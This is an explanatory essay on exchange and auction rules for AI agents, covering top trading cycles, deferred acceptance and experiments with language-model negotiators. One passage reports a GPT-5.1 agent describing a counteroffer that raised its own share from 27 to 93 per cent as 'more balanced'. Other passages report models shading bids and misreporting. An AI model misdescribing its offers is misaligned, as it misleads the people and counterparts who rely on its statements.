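Some exchanges don't involve money at all. Suppose agents A, B and C hold the morning, afternoon and evening slots on a shared machine, and their users rank the slots as follows:

| Agent | Holds | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Morning | Afternoon | Evening | Morning |
| B | Afternoon | Evening | Morning | Afternoon |
| C | Evening | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |

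Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published the *top trading cycles* rule in 1974 and credited it to David Gale. Each agent starts by pointing to the holder of its favorite slot. Here A points to B, B points to C and C points to A. The three form a ring, and each receives the slot held by the agent it points to, so every user gets their first choice. At least one ring always forms, and an agent that prefers its own item forms a ring by itself. The agents in rings leave with the items they chose, and the others repeat the procedure with what remains.

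Now suppose B's first choice is the morning. A and B point to each other and swap, which leaves C with the evening, its last choice. C can't improve on this. Whether it claims to want the afternoon most or refuses everything except the morning, A and B still swap and C keeps the evening.

This holds for any number of agents. An agent can't break up a ring that it isn't part of. It also loses nothing by pointing to its favorite first, because anyone whose pointer leads to it, directly or through others, will stay in the market as long as it does. A less desirable item that it could have had in an earlier round will therefore still be available later. When agents have strict rankings, groups can't gain by lying together either, according to the summary of earlier proofs in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (2026). If some users are indifferent between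 items and the operator breaks ties in a fixed order, groups can sometimes gain by lying together.

Without a price, a stubborn agent has no surplus to demand. But the rule ignores how strongly users feel. If C's user badly needs the morning and B's user only slightly prefers it, B still gets it, because C has nothing that A or B wants and can't offer compensation.

### Matching customers with firms

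Top trading cycles works for items that have no preferences over who gets them. When both sides have preferences, the standard rule is *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962. Suppose that A, B and C now act for customers who each want a repair at a standard fee, and that firms X, Y and Z can each take one job. A and C rank the firms X, Y, Z, while B ranks them Y, X, Z. Firm X prefers B, then A, then C. Firm Y prefers A, then B, then C. Z's preferences don't matter in this example because it receives only one application.

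1. A and C apply to X, and B applies to Y. X provisionally accepts A and rejects C. Y provisionally accepts B.
2. C applies to Y, which keeps B and rejects C.
3. C applies to Z, which accepts. Nobody is left to apply, so all the provisional matches become final.

A and B get their first choices. No customer can gain by lying, because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that applies, but the firms can. Suppose X falsely claims to prefer C to A and otherwise reports its preferences truthfully. In the first round it keeps C and rejects A, who then applies to Y. Y prefers A and rejects B, so B applies to X. X accepts B, its true favorite, and drops C, who ends up at Z as before.

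Switching which side applies would only move the problem to the other. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no rule can be strategy-proof for both sides if it also guarantees that no customer and firm would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. If the other side consists of resources with fixed priority lists, such as places in a queue, the rule is fully strategy-proof because the resources have no interests to misreport.

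A larger market helps here, as it does in double auctions. *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Kojima and Pathak, 2009) showed that the share of participants who could gain by lying when the others are honest approaches zero as the market grows. The result requires that applicants list only a limited number of options and have sufficiently independent preferences.

### Why pairwise swaps are not enough

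In the original three-slot example, no two agents could give each other their first choices. If A and C swap, C gets its first choice and A its second, but B is left with its last. B can then offer A the afternoon, which A prefers, in exchange for the morning. If A accepts, C is left out and can offer B the evening, which B prefers to the morning. Whichever pair agrees to swap, the third agent can make one of them a better offer.

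A stubborn agent may benefit when the operator allows only swaps between two agents. Suppose the operator would normally pair A with C. If A refuses anything but the afternoon, its first choice, that swap cannot happen. If the operator then pairs A with B instead, A gets the afternoon.

The difficulty extends beyond pairs. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, proved that no strategy-proof rule can cap the length of rings below the number of agents and still meet three modest conditions:

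- An agent that likes its own item best keeps it.
- Two agents that each want the other's item most swap.
- If agent $j$ wants agent $i$'s item most, and $i$ ranks $j$'s item second, then either $i$ gets its first choice or the two swap.

Ekici and Yenmez show that top trading cycles is the only strategy-proof rule that meets these conditions. If $s+1$ agents each want the next one's item most, and everyone else prefers to keep their own, top trading cycles uses a ring of $s+1$ agents. A cap of $s$ agents per ring forbids this, so no strategy-proof rule can meet the conditions under that cap. With a cap of two, no set of pairwise swaps satisfies the third condition in the example with three slots, even if the agents are honest.

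Agents that barter one to one are in effect limited to rings of two. With money, they could replace a longer ring with ordinary sales. A could sell the morning to C and buy the afternoon from B, but each sale would then raise the question of who sets the price. Kidney exchanges have a better reason to cap ring length than digital markets do, because a long ring of kidney swaps requires many operations at the same time, while an operator can record a ring of digital swaps of any length in one step.

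Ekici and Yenmez point out that the result doesn't apply to patients who are indifferent between all compatible kidneys, for whom strategy-proof pairwise rules exist. *Exchange rights and vacancy priorities* (2026) considers employees who may exchange posts only within their own category. Under its conditions, a strategy-proof rule can limit each exchange to a given number of people if and only if no category has more members than that. A marketplace could therefore make short rings safe from manipulation by dividing its agents into small groups, but it would lose every worthwhile swap between groups.

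*Pair rationality and top trading cycles on single-peaked and single-dipped domains* (2026) found that top trading cycles is no longer the only suitable rule when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the items lie on a line, as time slots do, and each user likes an item less the farther it is from their favorite in either direction. The proof about caps depends on top trading cycles being the only suitable rule, so it doesn't apply to these preferences, but this doesn't show that a capped rule would work.

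### One step at a time

The *Crawler* is a rule for single-peaked preferences that uses only swaps between neighbors. Suppose A holds the morning and wants the evening, B holds the afternoon and wants the morning, and C holds the evening and wants the afternoon. A and B swap first, which gives B its favorite slot and brings A closer to its own. A then swaps the afternoon for C's evening. These two swaps produce the same result as a ring of three because A is willing to temporarily hold a slot it doesn't want to keep.

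The Crawler can also be easier to understand. In its step-by-step version, an agent only decides at each step whether it prefers the neighboring slot to the one it holds. Moving to a better slot is safe whatever the others do, so this version is obviously strategy-proof. Top trading cycles has no obviously strategy-proof version with five agents.

In *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026) tested both rules on 200 students in Osaka. In each of 20 rounds, students were placed in new groups of five, given new preferences, and had to reallocate five items on a line. One round counted for payment, which ranged from 250 yen for a student's least preferred item to 2,250 yen for the favorite. In the static versions, students submitted a full ranking, while in the gradual versions they chose step by step. The experimenters picked problems in which all four versions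 would give the same result if everyone was honest, so any differences came from the students' behavior.

| Version | Efficiency | Honest first choice | Honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual Crawler | 93.3% | 94.2% | 62.6% |
| Static top trading cycles | 86.3% | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| Static Crawler | 81.0% | 55.1% | 49.4% |
| Gradual top trading cycles | 80.5% | 52.3% | 52.3% |

Efficiency here compares the students' total score, based on how they ranked the items they received, with the score under honest play. The gradual Crawler did best and the gradual version of top trading cycles did worst, so breaking a rule into steps wasn't enough by itself. Students in both gradual versions could learn that someone else had taken the item they had chosen, so that feedback can't explain the difference between them. The four versions performed about equally in the first three rounds, and the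 gradual Crawler led in every round after that.

Its lead over static top trading cycles is less certain than it appears in the table. Each version had only two sessions of 25 students, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for students in the same session influencing each other's results. Students were also slightly more likely to be honest throughout under static top trading cycles, although that version gave them only one chance to be dishonest.

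## How language-model agents behave under these rules

The students in Osaka often misreported their preferences even though honesty was always their best strategy. Language models might do better, because many can follow a proof that honesty is the best strategy, or worse, because developers train them to be agreeable. Much of the evidence comes from unstructured haggling, where toughness should be most likely to help.

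### Haggling for real people

For Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude interview each of 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what bargaining style. The answers became instructions for the employee's agent, which then traded on Slack with no further human input. Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people, who carried out the deals from only one of them. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Two of the four versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

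Many items sold in more than one version of the experiment, so Anthropic could estimate how much the model affected the price. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12.

Instructions to negotiate hard seemed to matter less. Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told them to bargain aggressively and start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave such instructions did get about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the effect of the instructions was no longer significant.

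Adjusting for asking price is right if aggressive sellers owned better things. But asking for more is also one way a tough seller gets more money, and the adjustment removes that part of the effect. Project Deal can't separate the two explanations, because Anthropic randomized the models but not the instructions, and each person's instructions stayed the same in every version. An instruction to negotiate hard also falls short of a commitment, because the agent could still give in and the other agents couldn't see what its user had told it.

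In a second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their taste, and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the results more than the instructions did. But swapping single books leaves less room for hard bargaining than a sale does, so this is weak evidence that tough bargaining doesn't help.

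Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Random guessing would match 22 or 23 on average.

A strategy-proof rule can't correct an agent's mistakes about what its user wants. Under top trading cycles, an agent would have no reason to misstate its ranking, but that ranking would often be wrong. Its user could even end up trading a book they liked for one they didn't. When agents know this little about their users, interviewing users for longer may help more than improving the rule.

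### Hard and soft bargainers

Simulated haggles can cover far more cases than an office market. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations. The entrants came from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan. The paper reports that warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. If some dominant agents refuse to concede, their average earnings depend on how many of the others also refuse, as in the opening haggle.

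Researchers disagree about whether models bargain too hard or concede too much by default. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models opened at the extremes of the range where a deal was possible and aimed for fixed points regardless of their bargaining power. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) found that general-purpose models concede too much as sellers. A seller with several possible buyers should look for the buyer who values the item most before settling, but the models made concessions without searching. The paper attributes this to training that rewards politeness and cooperation.

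Models also use private information poorly. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in price negotiations over cheap goods, with 80 trials per condition and up to six rounds per trial. In some trials only the seller's agent knew both sides' figures, and in others only the buyer's agent did. With all five models, the better-informed side got less, although theory predicts it will get more. When the seller's agent was better informed, the buyer's side took about 70 per cent of the gains with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 60 per cent with GPT-5.5. One possible reason is that an agent that can see both figures aims for the middle, while an agent that sees only its own asks for more.

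A stronger model doesn't always get its user a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain deals and raised the retail price from 60 to 120, which left more profit for the two firms to divide. The split stayed fairly stable with the flagship OpenAI model but moved towards the buyer with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. At the higher price, the buyer made significantly more profit with GPT-4o-mini than with the flagship model. More capable models tended to divide the gains more evenly.

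Estimates of how much a stronger agent helps also vary. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more in retail negotiations, far less than the difference in Project Deal. Used goods have no list price to anchor the bargaining, which may explain part of the gap.

Researchers are now ranking models as negotiators. *PieArena* (2026) set models against one another in more than 25,000 negotiations based on business-school cases and collected 167 human sessions for comparison. A Yale analysis covers 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, but the announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), names neither the models nor the winner. Such rankings could themselves drive selection if firms use them to choose agents. Ranking agents by how much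 they earn would favor different agents than ranking them by how far they beat their counterparts. In the earlier example, the second measure rewarded stubbornness even at a fixed price.

### The first offer wins

Competition between sellers normally limits what a stubborn seller can charge, but only if buyers compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, where customers' agents search for restaurants and contractors, talk to the businesses' agents and pay for orders. The best models came close to the highest possible total benefit when the search tool worked ideally, but did much worse as the market grew.

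All the models showed a severe bias toward the first proposal they received. As a result, responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Selection in such a market would favor fast sellers and do little to remove a seller that insists on 8, if that seller answers before a rival willing to accept 6.

The operator could remove the reward for speed by holding all proposals until a deadline, as in a sealed-bid auction, and then showing them together in random order. A buyer's agent might still favor the proposal at the top of the list, but no seller could reach that position by answering first.

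### What agents do with each other's figures

The clearest evidence that models respond to strategic opportunities comes from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and told every agent to maximize its own gains. They kept the rules of each game the same and changed what the agents knew about each other. In most tests, all the agents in a game ran on the same model.

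In one game, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent exchanged price offers, and the last message could only accept or refuse. With a limit of two messages, the first agent therefore made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only that a profitable price existed, sellers that started kept 69 per cent of the gains on average. When both agents knew the exact value and cost, those sellers kept 97 per cent, which would mean a price of about 9.70 in the opening haggle. If the buyer started instead, the seller's share fell to 0.4 per cent.

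The rule made the starter's demand final, so no agent had to be stubborn to get these results. The responding agents agreed to take almost nothing because refusing would have left them with even less.

Longer conversations reveal more about the models' motives. The starter also makes the last offer when the limit is four or six messages, so a starter interested only in profit could refuse everything until then and still demand nearly all the gains. Most models didn't do this. With exact figures, the average fairness score of Claude Opus 5.5's deals rose from 0.24 with two messages (equivalent to a split of about 94 to 6) to 0.92 with six (about 64 to 36), on a scale where an equal split scores 1.

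Grok 4.7 stayed closer to the theory. Its sellers still kept 98.7 per cent of the gains when they started a six-message conversation. GPT-5.1 was in between. When it knew the exact figures, it held out until the last possible offer in 17 of 30 negotiations and raised its demand at that point in 13 of them. When it knew only that a deal was possible, it held out in 5 and raised its demand in 2. In a different game, a GPT-5.1 agent made a counteroffer that raised its own share from 27 to 93 per cent and described it as "more balanced". The other agent objected, and they reached a more even deal.

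Exact figures helped the two sides agree in some of these negotiations. With four messages, the share of GPT-5.1's negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 70 to 93 per cent, though the deals became much less equal. In double auctions, the same kind of information led to fewer deals.

### A double auction that gets worse with more information

In each auction, three buyers each submitted one bid and three sellers each submitted one ask, all at the same time. The operator matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. If a pair's bid was at least as high as its ask, the pair traded at the midpoint of the two. This is the halfway rule applied to each pair, so honesty isn't the best strategy.

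Erdogan and colleagues ran 30 such markets for each model under each condition. In one condition, agents knew who ranked higher or lower on value and cost, and in another they also knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows the share of possible gains that the traders achieved.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
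| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The agents' bids and asks matched the right traders. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, those pairs could have produced more than 99 per cent of the possible gains. But once sellers could see the exact figures, they set their asks further above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Many bids were then lower than the matching asks.

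Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and the seller's cost is 0. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might cautiously bid 7 and the seller might ask 3, and they trade at 5. If both know there is a gain of 10 to divide, the buyer might bid 4 and the seller might ask 6, so they don't trade and lose the whole gain. If they were haggling, they could still back down, but in a one-shot auction they can't revise their offers. Lost trades were most common in the markets with the widest margins, because those had the most gain to divide. In markets with narrow margins, several models completed more trades when they knew the exact figures.

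The effect also appeared when different models faced each other. The researchers tested all six pairings of four of the models, and every pairing did worse with exact figures, by 5 to 15 percentage points. The confidence intervals reflect differences between markets but not how much a model's answers vary when it plays the same market again, so small differences such as Claude Sonnet 5's may mean little. The drops of about 30 points are harder to attribute to that variation.

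Under a strategy-proof rule such as McAfee's, knowing the other traders' figures gives an agent no reason to change its own. The experiment didn't test such a rule, so it doesn't establish that the same models would bid honestly under one. It does show the weakness of a rule that relies on agents not knowing each other's figures. An operator can hide the figures, but agents may still infer them from past deals.

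### Two resources and ten

Hiding information can also prevent good deals. In a third game from *Who Should Know What?*, two agents swapped quantities of several resources that they valued differently. With two resources, knowing which one the other agent preferred was usually enough to find a good swap. Giving the agents exact values as well lowered the gains from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol, but raised them from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

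The losses came partly from counteroffers that gave the proposer more but reduced the total. In a set of markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to exploit the first, GPT-6 Sol averaged 1.50 such counteroffers per negotiation when it knew the exact values, up from 0.63 when it knew only the ranking. With exact values, the second agent's gain rose by 11 per cent of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22 per cent.

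With ten resources, there are many more possible swaps, and rankings alone aren't enough to find the best ones. Showing agents exact values increased the gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent of the maximum. A marketplace for complicated deals therefore can't simply hide everything from the agents, because some of the information they need to find a good deal could also help them exploit each other.

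Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that proposed the swap with the highest total gain, subject to both agents accepting it. When given exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum total gain, even in markets where direct negotiation worked better when only rankings were available. But the researchers supplied the true values, whereas a real operator would have to ask the agents for them, and an agent might gain by misreporting.

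### Sealed bids and submitted rankings

Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in sealed-bid, second-price auctions for one item, where honesty is the best strategy. Each model took part in 30 trials. One bid its exact value in every trial, while the other did so in only one, although its bids were usually close. In both models' auctions, the item always went to the user who valued it most.

The model that reported honestly in all 30 trials could still have a misreport rate of nearly 10 per cent. The other model's small misreports may hardly matter. If an agent values an item at 10 and bids 9.80 against a rival bid that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, it loses an average of 0.002 per auction, out of an expected profit of 5. Selection on profit would take a very long time to remove such a habit.

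The same study compared free conversation with haggling under a fixed format of offers and replies. Every negotiation succeeded with the format, while about 97 per cent of free conversations succeeded with one model and 93.3 per cent with the other, a difference of one or two deals in 30 trials. An earlier pass had shown a much larger gap because the software that read the conversations had missed some agreements. Even with the format, an attempt to divide items among three agents succeeded in only 4.2 per cent of trials.

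A software layer that checked each message against the negotiation rules made results less variable. Such a check can catch an offer made out of turn, but identifying a falsely stated value requires knowing the real one. The researchers knew the real value because they had written it into the agent's instructions.

Matching rules that don't use money also seem to work better than free negotiation. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studies agents in one-to-one matching markets described as hiring, high-school admissions or nursery places. Matches made by a central rule were generally more efficient than those the agents negotiated themselves, and less likely to leave two participants who preferred each other to their own matches. Under deferred acceptance, the models reported their preferences truthfully at substantially higher rates than people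 in comparable experiments.

### Incentives or habit

If incentives made agents honest, agents should lie more when they can gain from it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* allows a rough test of this. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance isn't. It sometimes sets aside a participant's priority when that priority blocks others without helping its holder, and participants can exploit this adjustment by submitting a false ranking. Hoshino and colleagues found that agents were not always more honest under top trading cycles.

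That could mean that the models are honest out of habit or that they couldn't find a profitable lie. People are often truthful under the adjusted rule too, and exploiting it requires predicting a long chain of applications. But in the double auction, it is easy to see that a lower bid means a lower price. The models shaded their bids there, and most shaded them more when they could see how much there was to gain.

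The instructions probably matter as well. Agents told to maximize their own gains have less reason to be fair out of habit, but in long conversations most models still shared the gains more evenly than they had to. By contrast, the near-honest bidder in the second-price auction departed slightly from the truth, even though doing so could never help it. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, discussed earlier, also suggests that models respond to how a rule is presented as well as to its incentives. Current models seem to exploit opportunities that are easy to see, and often miss or pass up the others.

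The difference matters to an operator because training can change habits. Agents that are honest by habit might bid honestly for months under the halfway rule. But the first developer to train an agent on trading profits could teach it to shade its bids, and other developers would have to follow. Under a strategy-proof rule, the same training would give an agent no reason to become less honest, although it might not correct misreports that don't reduce its profits.

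*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* already uses reinforcement learning to train models on bargaining results, with the aim of correcting sellers' excessive concessions. If the training works, sellers' agents will concede less, as the selection models predict for free haggling.

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, comes closer to studying a whole population. It treats each language model as a strategy, estimates how the models do against one another when dividing a set of items, and looks for equilibria. Applying the method of Phelps and colleagues to language models, under free haggling and under a neutral fixed price, would test whether the rule changes which agents spread. The test would need some agents that can't concede, because a model only told to be tough may give in when a deal is about to fail.

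## Commitments and refusals outside the market's rules

A strategy-proof rule's guarantee assumes that participants take part, can't trade elsewhere and will abide by the result. If one of these assumptions fails, an agent may still profit from being stubborn.

### Scaring rivals away from an auction

Suppose a second-price auction has no reserve price and costs 1 to enter, perhaps because bidders have to inspect the item. One agent's user values the item at 10, and everyone knows this agent always bids 100. A rival whose user values the item at 12 would lose and waste the entry cost, so it stays away. The stubborn agent pays nothing for the item and earns 9 after its entry cost. If both had entered and bid honestly, the rival would have won at a price of 10 and earned 1, while the first agent would have lost 1.

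Once the rival has entered, bidding honestly is still its best strategy. But it decides whether to enter based on whom it expects to meet, so an opponent's visible disposition can change its behavior. The rival enters only if it expects to pay less than 11, so a known bid of 11.50 keeps it out as well as a bid of 100. If two agents with values of 10 meet and both bid 11.50, each loses an average of 1.75, compared with 46 if both bid 100. Selection is therefore more likely to favor modest overbidding.

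Companies have used similar threats. In 1995, the drug company Glaxo offered £9 billion for Wellcome and let it be known that it "would almost certainly top a rival bid". Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, reports that Zeneca was willing to offer about £10 billion if it could be sure of winning, and that Roche considered £11 billion. Bidding would have cost tens of millions of pounds, and neither company entered. Glaxo may not have been bluffing, since Wellcome was worth slightly more to it than to the others. When bidding is expensive, a bidder with a high value can scare off rivals without bluffing.

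A company can also make overbidding credible by changing its own incentives. In 1999, the broadcaster BSkyB tried to buy Manchester United, which received 7 per cent of the Premier League's television revenue. As the club's owner, BSkyB would have received 7 per cent of the price of the league's broadcasting rights even if a rival won them, which would have given it a reason to push up the bidding. According to Klemperer, the UK government blocked the takeover largely because this incentive would have discouraged other bidders.

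If buyers arrive one at a time, an early one can deter the rest with a high opening offer, known as a *jump bid*. *When are Auctions Best?* (Bulow and Klemperer, 2007) compares such a sale with an auction where all buyers decide whether to enter before anyone bids. Suppose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, each buyer pays 1 to learn its own value, and the supply of possible buyers is endless. The first buyer with a value above 2.25 bids 2.25, so later buyers know only that this bidder's value is between 2.25 and 10. Competing with the bidder would earn them 1 on average, which just covers the entry cost, so they stay away. The item sells for 2.25, whereas an auction would attract two buyers and bring in 3.33 on average.

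Closing entry before the bidding starts prevents jump bids, but buyers then have less information when they decide whether to enter. In this example, total gains after entry costs fall from 4.84 to 4.67. Closing entry also does nothing about an agent already known for overbidding.

### Making the threat costly

The operator can weaken such a reputation by hiding who is taking part. Suppose the rival with a value of 12 knows only that a third of the other agents always bid 100, while the rest bid their true value of 10. The rival enters because it has a two-in-three chance of earning 1 and a one-in-three chance of losing 1. An agent that bids 100 for an item worth 10 now wins at a price of 12 and loses 3, instead of earning the 9 it would have earned if the rival had stayed out.

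Anonymity makes it harder for a seller to check that a bidder can pay, and it can't stop an agent from announcing its own plans. Before a 1995 auction of US mobile-phone licenses, Pacific Telephone said in the *Wall Street Journal* that anyone who took California from it would never make money, and it ran full-page advertisements in the cities where its main competitors were based. The value of the Los Angeles license was hard to estimate, so outbidding Pacific Telephone, the best-informed company, would have suggested that the winner had paid too much. The license sold for $26 per inhabitant. In Chicago, where the main local phone company couldn't bid, a license that Klemperer describes as less valuable sold for $31 per inhabitant.

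Other remedies make the threat itself expensive:

- **A reserve price.** With a reserve of 8, the stubborn agent in the first example earns only 1. The rival still stays away, and the item goes unsold when nobody values it at 8 or more.
- **Payments for entering.** If the operator pays each entrant slightly more than 1, the rival enters and bids 12, and the stubborn agent loses about 2. But the operator may also end up paying agents that have no real interest in the item.
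- **Sealed bids that winners have to pay.** To keep the rival out of a first-price auction, the stubborn agent would have to be known to bid about 11, and it would then pay 11 for something worth 10. The operator also has to hide how many agents have entered, or the stubborn agent could commit to bidding 11 only when it has a rival.

Klemperer proposes a compromise, the Anglo-Dutch auction, in which the price rises until two bidders remain and each then submits a final sealed bid. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Weaker bidders have some chance of winning, so they are more willing to enter. But honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy, and the bidder with the higher value sometimes loses. An operator may therefore have to give up strategy-proofness within the auction to discourage commitments made before it.

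### Trading somewhere else

Suppose, as in the opening haggle, that a seller has a one-off item that costs them 0 and a buyer values it at 10. The seller can get around a platform's fixed price of 5 by selling only in private, at 8. The buyer will accept, and both will get the same payoffs as under free haggling.

The platform's rule satisfies voluntary participation if the seller's only alternative is not to trade. But this seller can also sell privately, and its commitment has raised what a private sale is worth to it. *Making it Safe to Use Centralized Markets* proposes a stricter standard, which is that for any action a participant could take outside the central market, some action inside it should earn at least as much, or nearly as much. A price of 5 fails this standard because the seller can get 8 elsewhere. Raising the price to 8 would meet it, but would also give the seller what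 it was holding out for.

Refusing to join can also mislead the other side. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990) models participation as a vote on whether to use a mechanism, where the other participants draw conclusions from an objection. If sellers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, honest sellers decline a price of 5 only when their cost is above 5. A buyer's agent that sees a refusal may guess that the cost is about 7.50, which makes a demand for 8 look reasonable. A seller with a cost of 0 can exploit this by refusing too, so sellers can still gain by pretending to have a high cost even when the price is fixed.

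Buyers' agents can respond with a commitment of their own, to trade only on the platform. If a share $y$ of them do this, a seller that deals only in private earns $8(1-y)$ per meeting, compared with 5 on the platform. Private dealing therefore earns less than the platform once $y$ is above 37.5 per cent. But each buyer would rather leave the commitment to others. A buyer willing to trade anywhere gets 2 from a private seller, while a committed buyer gets 0, and both get 5 from a seller on the platform.

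The platform could instead ban its members from trading with each other elsewhere. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, reports that wholesale car auction houses discourage buyers and sellers from talking in person, partly because they might trade off-site to avoid the fees. Social norms generally prevent this, and in extreme cases an auction house can bar the offenders from future sales. That threat works on dealers who return regularly, but not on someone with a single item to sell, who gets 8 instead of 5 and has no future sales to lose. The ban also makes it easier for the platform to raise its fees.

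A better protection is a market with many sellers of the same item, where a buyer can ignore the one that demands 8 and buy from another at 5. But Peivandi and Vohra (2021), in *Instability of Centralized Markets*, argue that any central market, including a large one, will fragment except in special circumstances. They give securities trading and online advertising as the most notable examples of fragmented markets.

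Uncertainty gives traders another reason to leave, even if none of them is stubborn. Arnosti, Immorlica and Lucier (2015) found in *The (Non)-Existence of Stable Mechanisms in Incomplete Information Environments* that when participants are unsure of each other's preferences, every mechanism is vulnerable to groups that sign binding contracts with one another instead of using the central matching system.

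Suppose a customer and a repair firm would each value a match with the other at 6. Depending on what others want, the central system will give one of them a match worth 10 and the other a match worth 0. Once they know the result, the one with the match worth 10 won't want to switch. But if each is equally likely to get the better match, each expects only 5 from the system, so both expect to do better by signing a contract with each other beforehand.

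The side with fewer alternatives usually has less say over where to trade. A seller with a unique item can choose the venue, while a seller with many close competitors has to go where the buyers are. Buyers and sellers can have sharply opposed preferences. Bulow and Klemperer cite a poll in which about 90 per cent of private equity firms disliked buying businesses through auctions, while almost as many preferred auctions when selling.

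### Walking away from the result

Some markets let participants cancel a deal after they see the terms. This can destroy the incentive to be honest under a rule that makes honesty best only on average. Write $o_i$ for what participant $i$ gets by quitting. Such a rule normally has to satisfy

$$E[u_i(v_i, r_{-i})] \ge E[u_i(r_i, r_{-i})],$$

where $E$ denotes an average over the others' honest reports. If participants can quit, the condition becomes

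$$E[\max\{u_i(v_i, r_{-i}),\, o_i\}] \ge E[\max\{u_i(r_i, r_{-i}),\, o_i\}].$$

A liar can now keep the good results of a lie and escape the bad ones.

Galavotti, Muto and Oyama (2008), in *On Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Ex Post Individual Rationality*, analyze this problem for partners who own equal shares of an asset. Both report a value, and the one with the higher report buys the other's half. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, their rule values the whole asset at

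$$h - \frac{h^2 - l^2}{20},$$

where $h$ is the higher report and $l$ the lower one. The buyer pays half of this. The price always lies between the two reports, so honest partners never regret taking part.

A partner who overstates its value raises the price when it sells but risks overpaying when it buys, as in the earlier example of shared ownership. A partner with a value of 2 gains an average of 0.87 by being honest and 0.67 by reporting 4. If it can cancel the deal afterwards, reporting 4 gains it an average of 0.96, because it sells whenever the other partner's value is above 4 and cancels whenever it would have to buy.

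The damage is sometimes harder to avoid. *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* (Compte and Jehiel) considers two parties who know how much there is to divide, but not what the other would get by walking away. If both have a veto and nobody subsidizes the deal, some worthwhile agreements will fail, even if the parties' private information is strongly correlated. *Ex Post Individually Rational Trading Mechanisms* (Forges, 1998) models trade between one seller and several buyers, and identifies a class of equilibria that correspond to mechanisms in which participants report honestly even though they can veto the outcome.

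Strategy-proof rules are safer when participants can quit. If no lie ever does better than honesty, and honesty never leaves a participant worse off than quitting, the right to quit can't make a lie profitable. Second-price auctions and posted prices meet both conditions, as long as the reports don't change what participants can get by quitting.

Free cancellation can remove the penalty for overbidding. An agent that bids 100 for an item worth 10 can default when the price is above 10. It then earns as much as an honest bidder, so selection no longer eliminates it. However, the seller loses the sale, and a rival who values the item at 12 doesn't get it. The agent can also threaten rivals before the auction at no risk. Klemperer describes an Australian auction of satellite-television licenses in which two bidders made many different bids for the same licenses and defaulted, without penalty,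 on the ones they didn't like.

A deposit that the agent forfeits by quitting restores the penalty. In the partnership example, a deposit of 0.25 is enough to make honesty best again for the partner with a value of 2. In an auction, even a small deposit makes overbidding less profitable than honesty, though a winner will still default if it would have to overpay by more than the deposit. Deposits tie up money, exclude users who have little of it, and penalize users who cancel for a good reason.

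Making participation binding from the start has a different drawback. If a rule promises a gain only on average, some participants will have to accept a loss, and cautious users may not sign up. The law may also forbid binding participation. *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design* points out that most labor contracts let employees leave, while employers are generally less free to replace them.

### Reopening the deal

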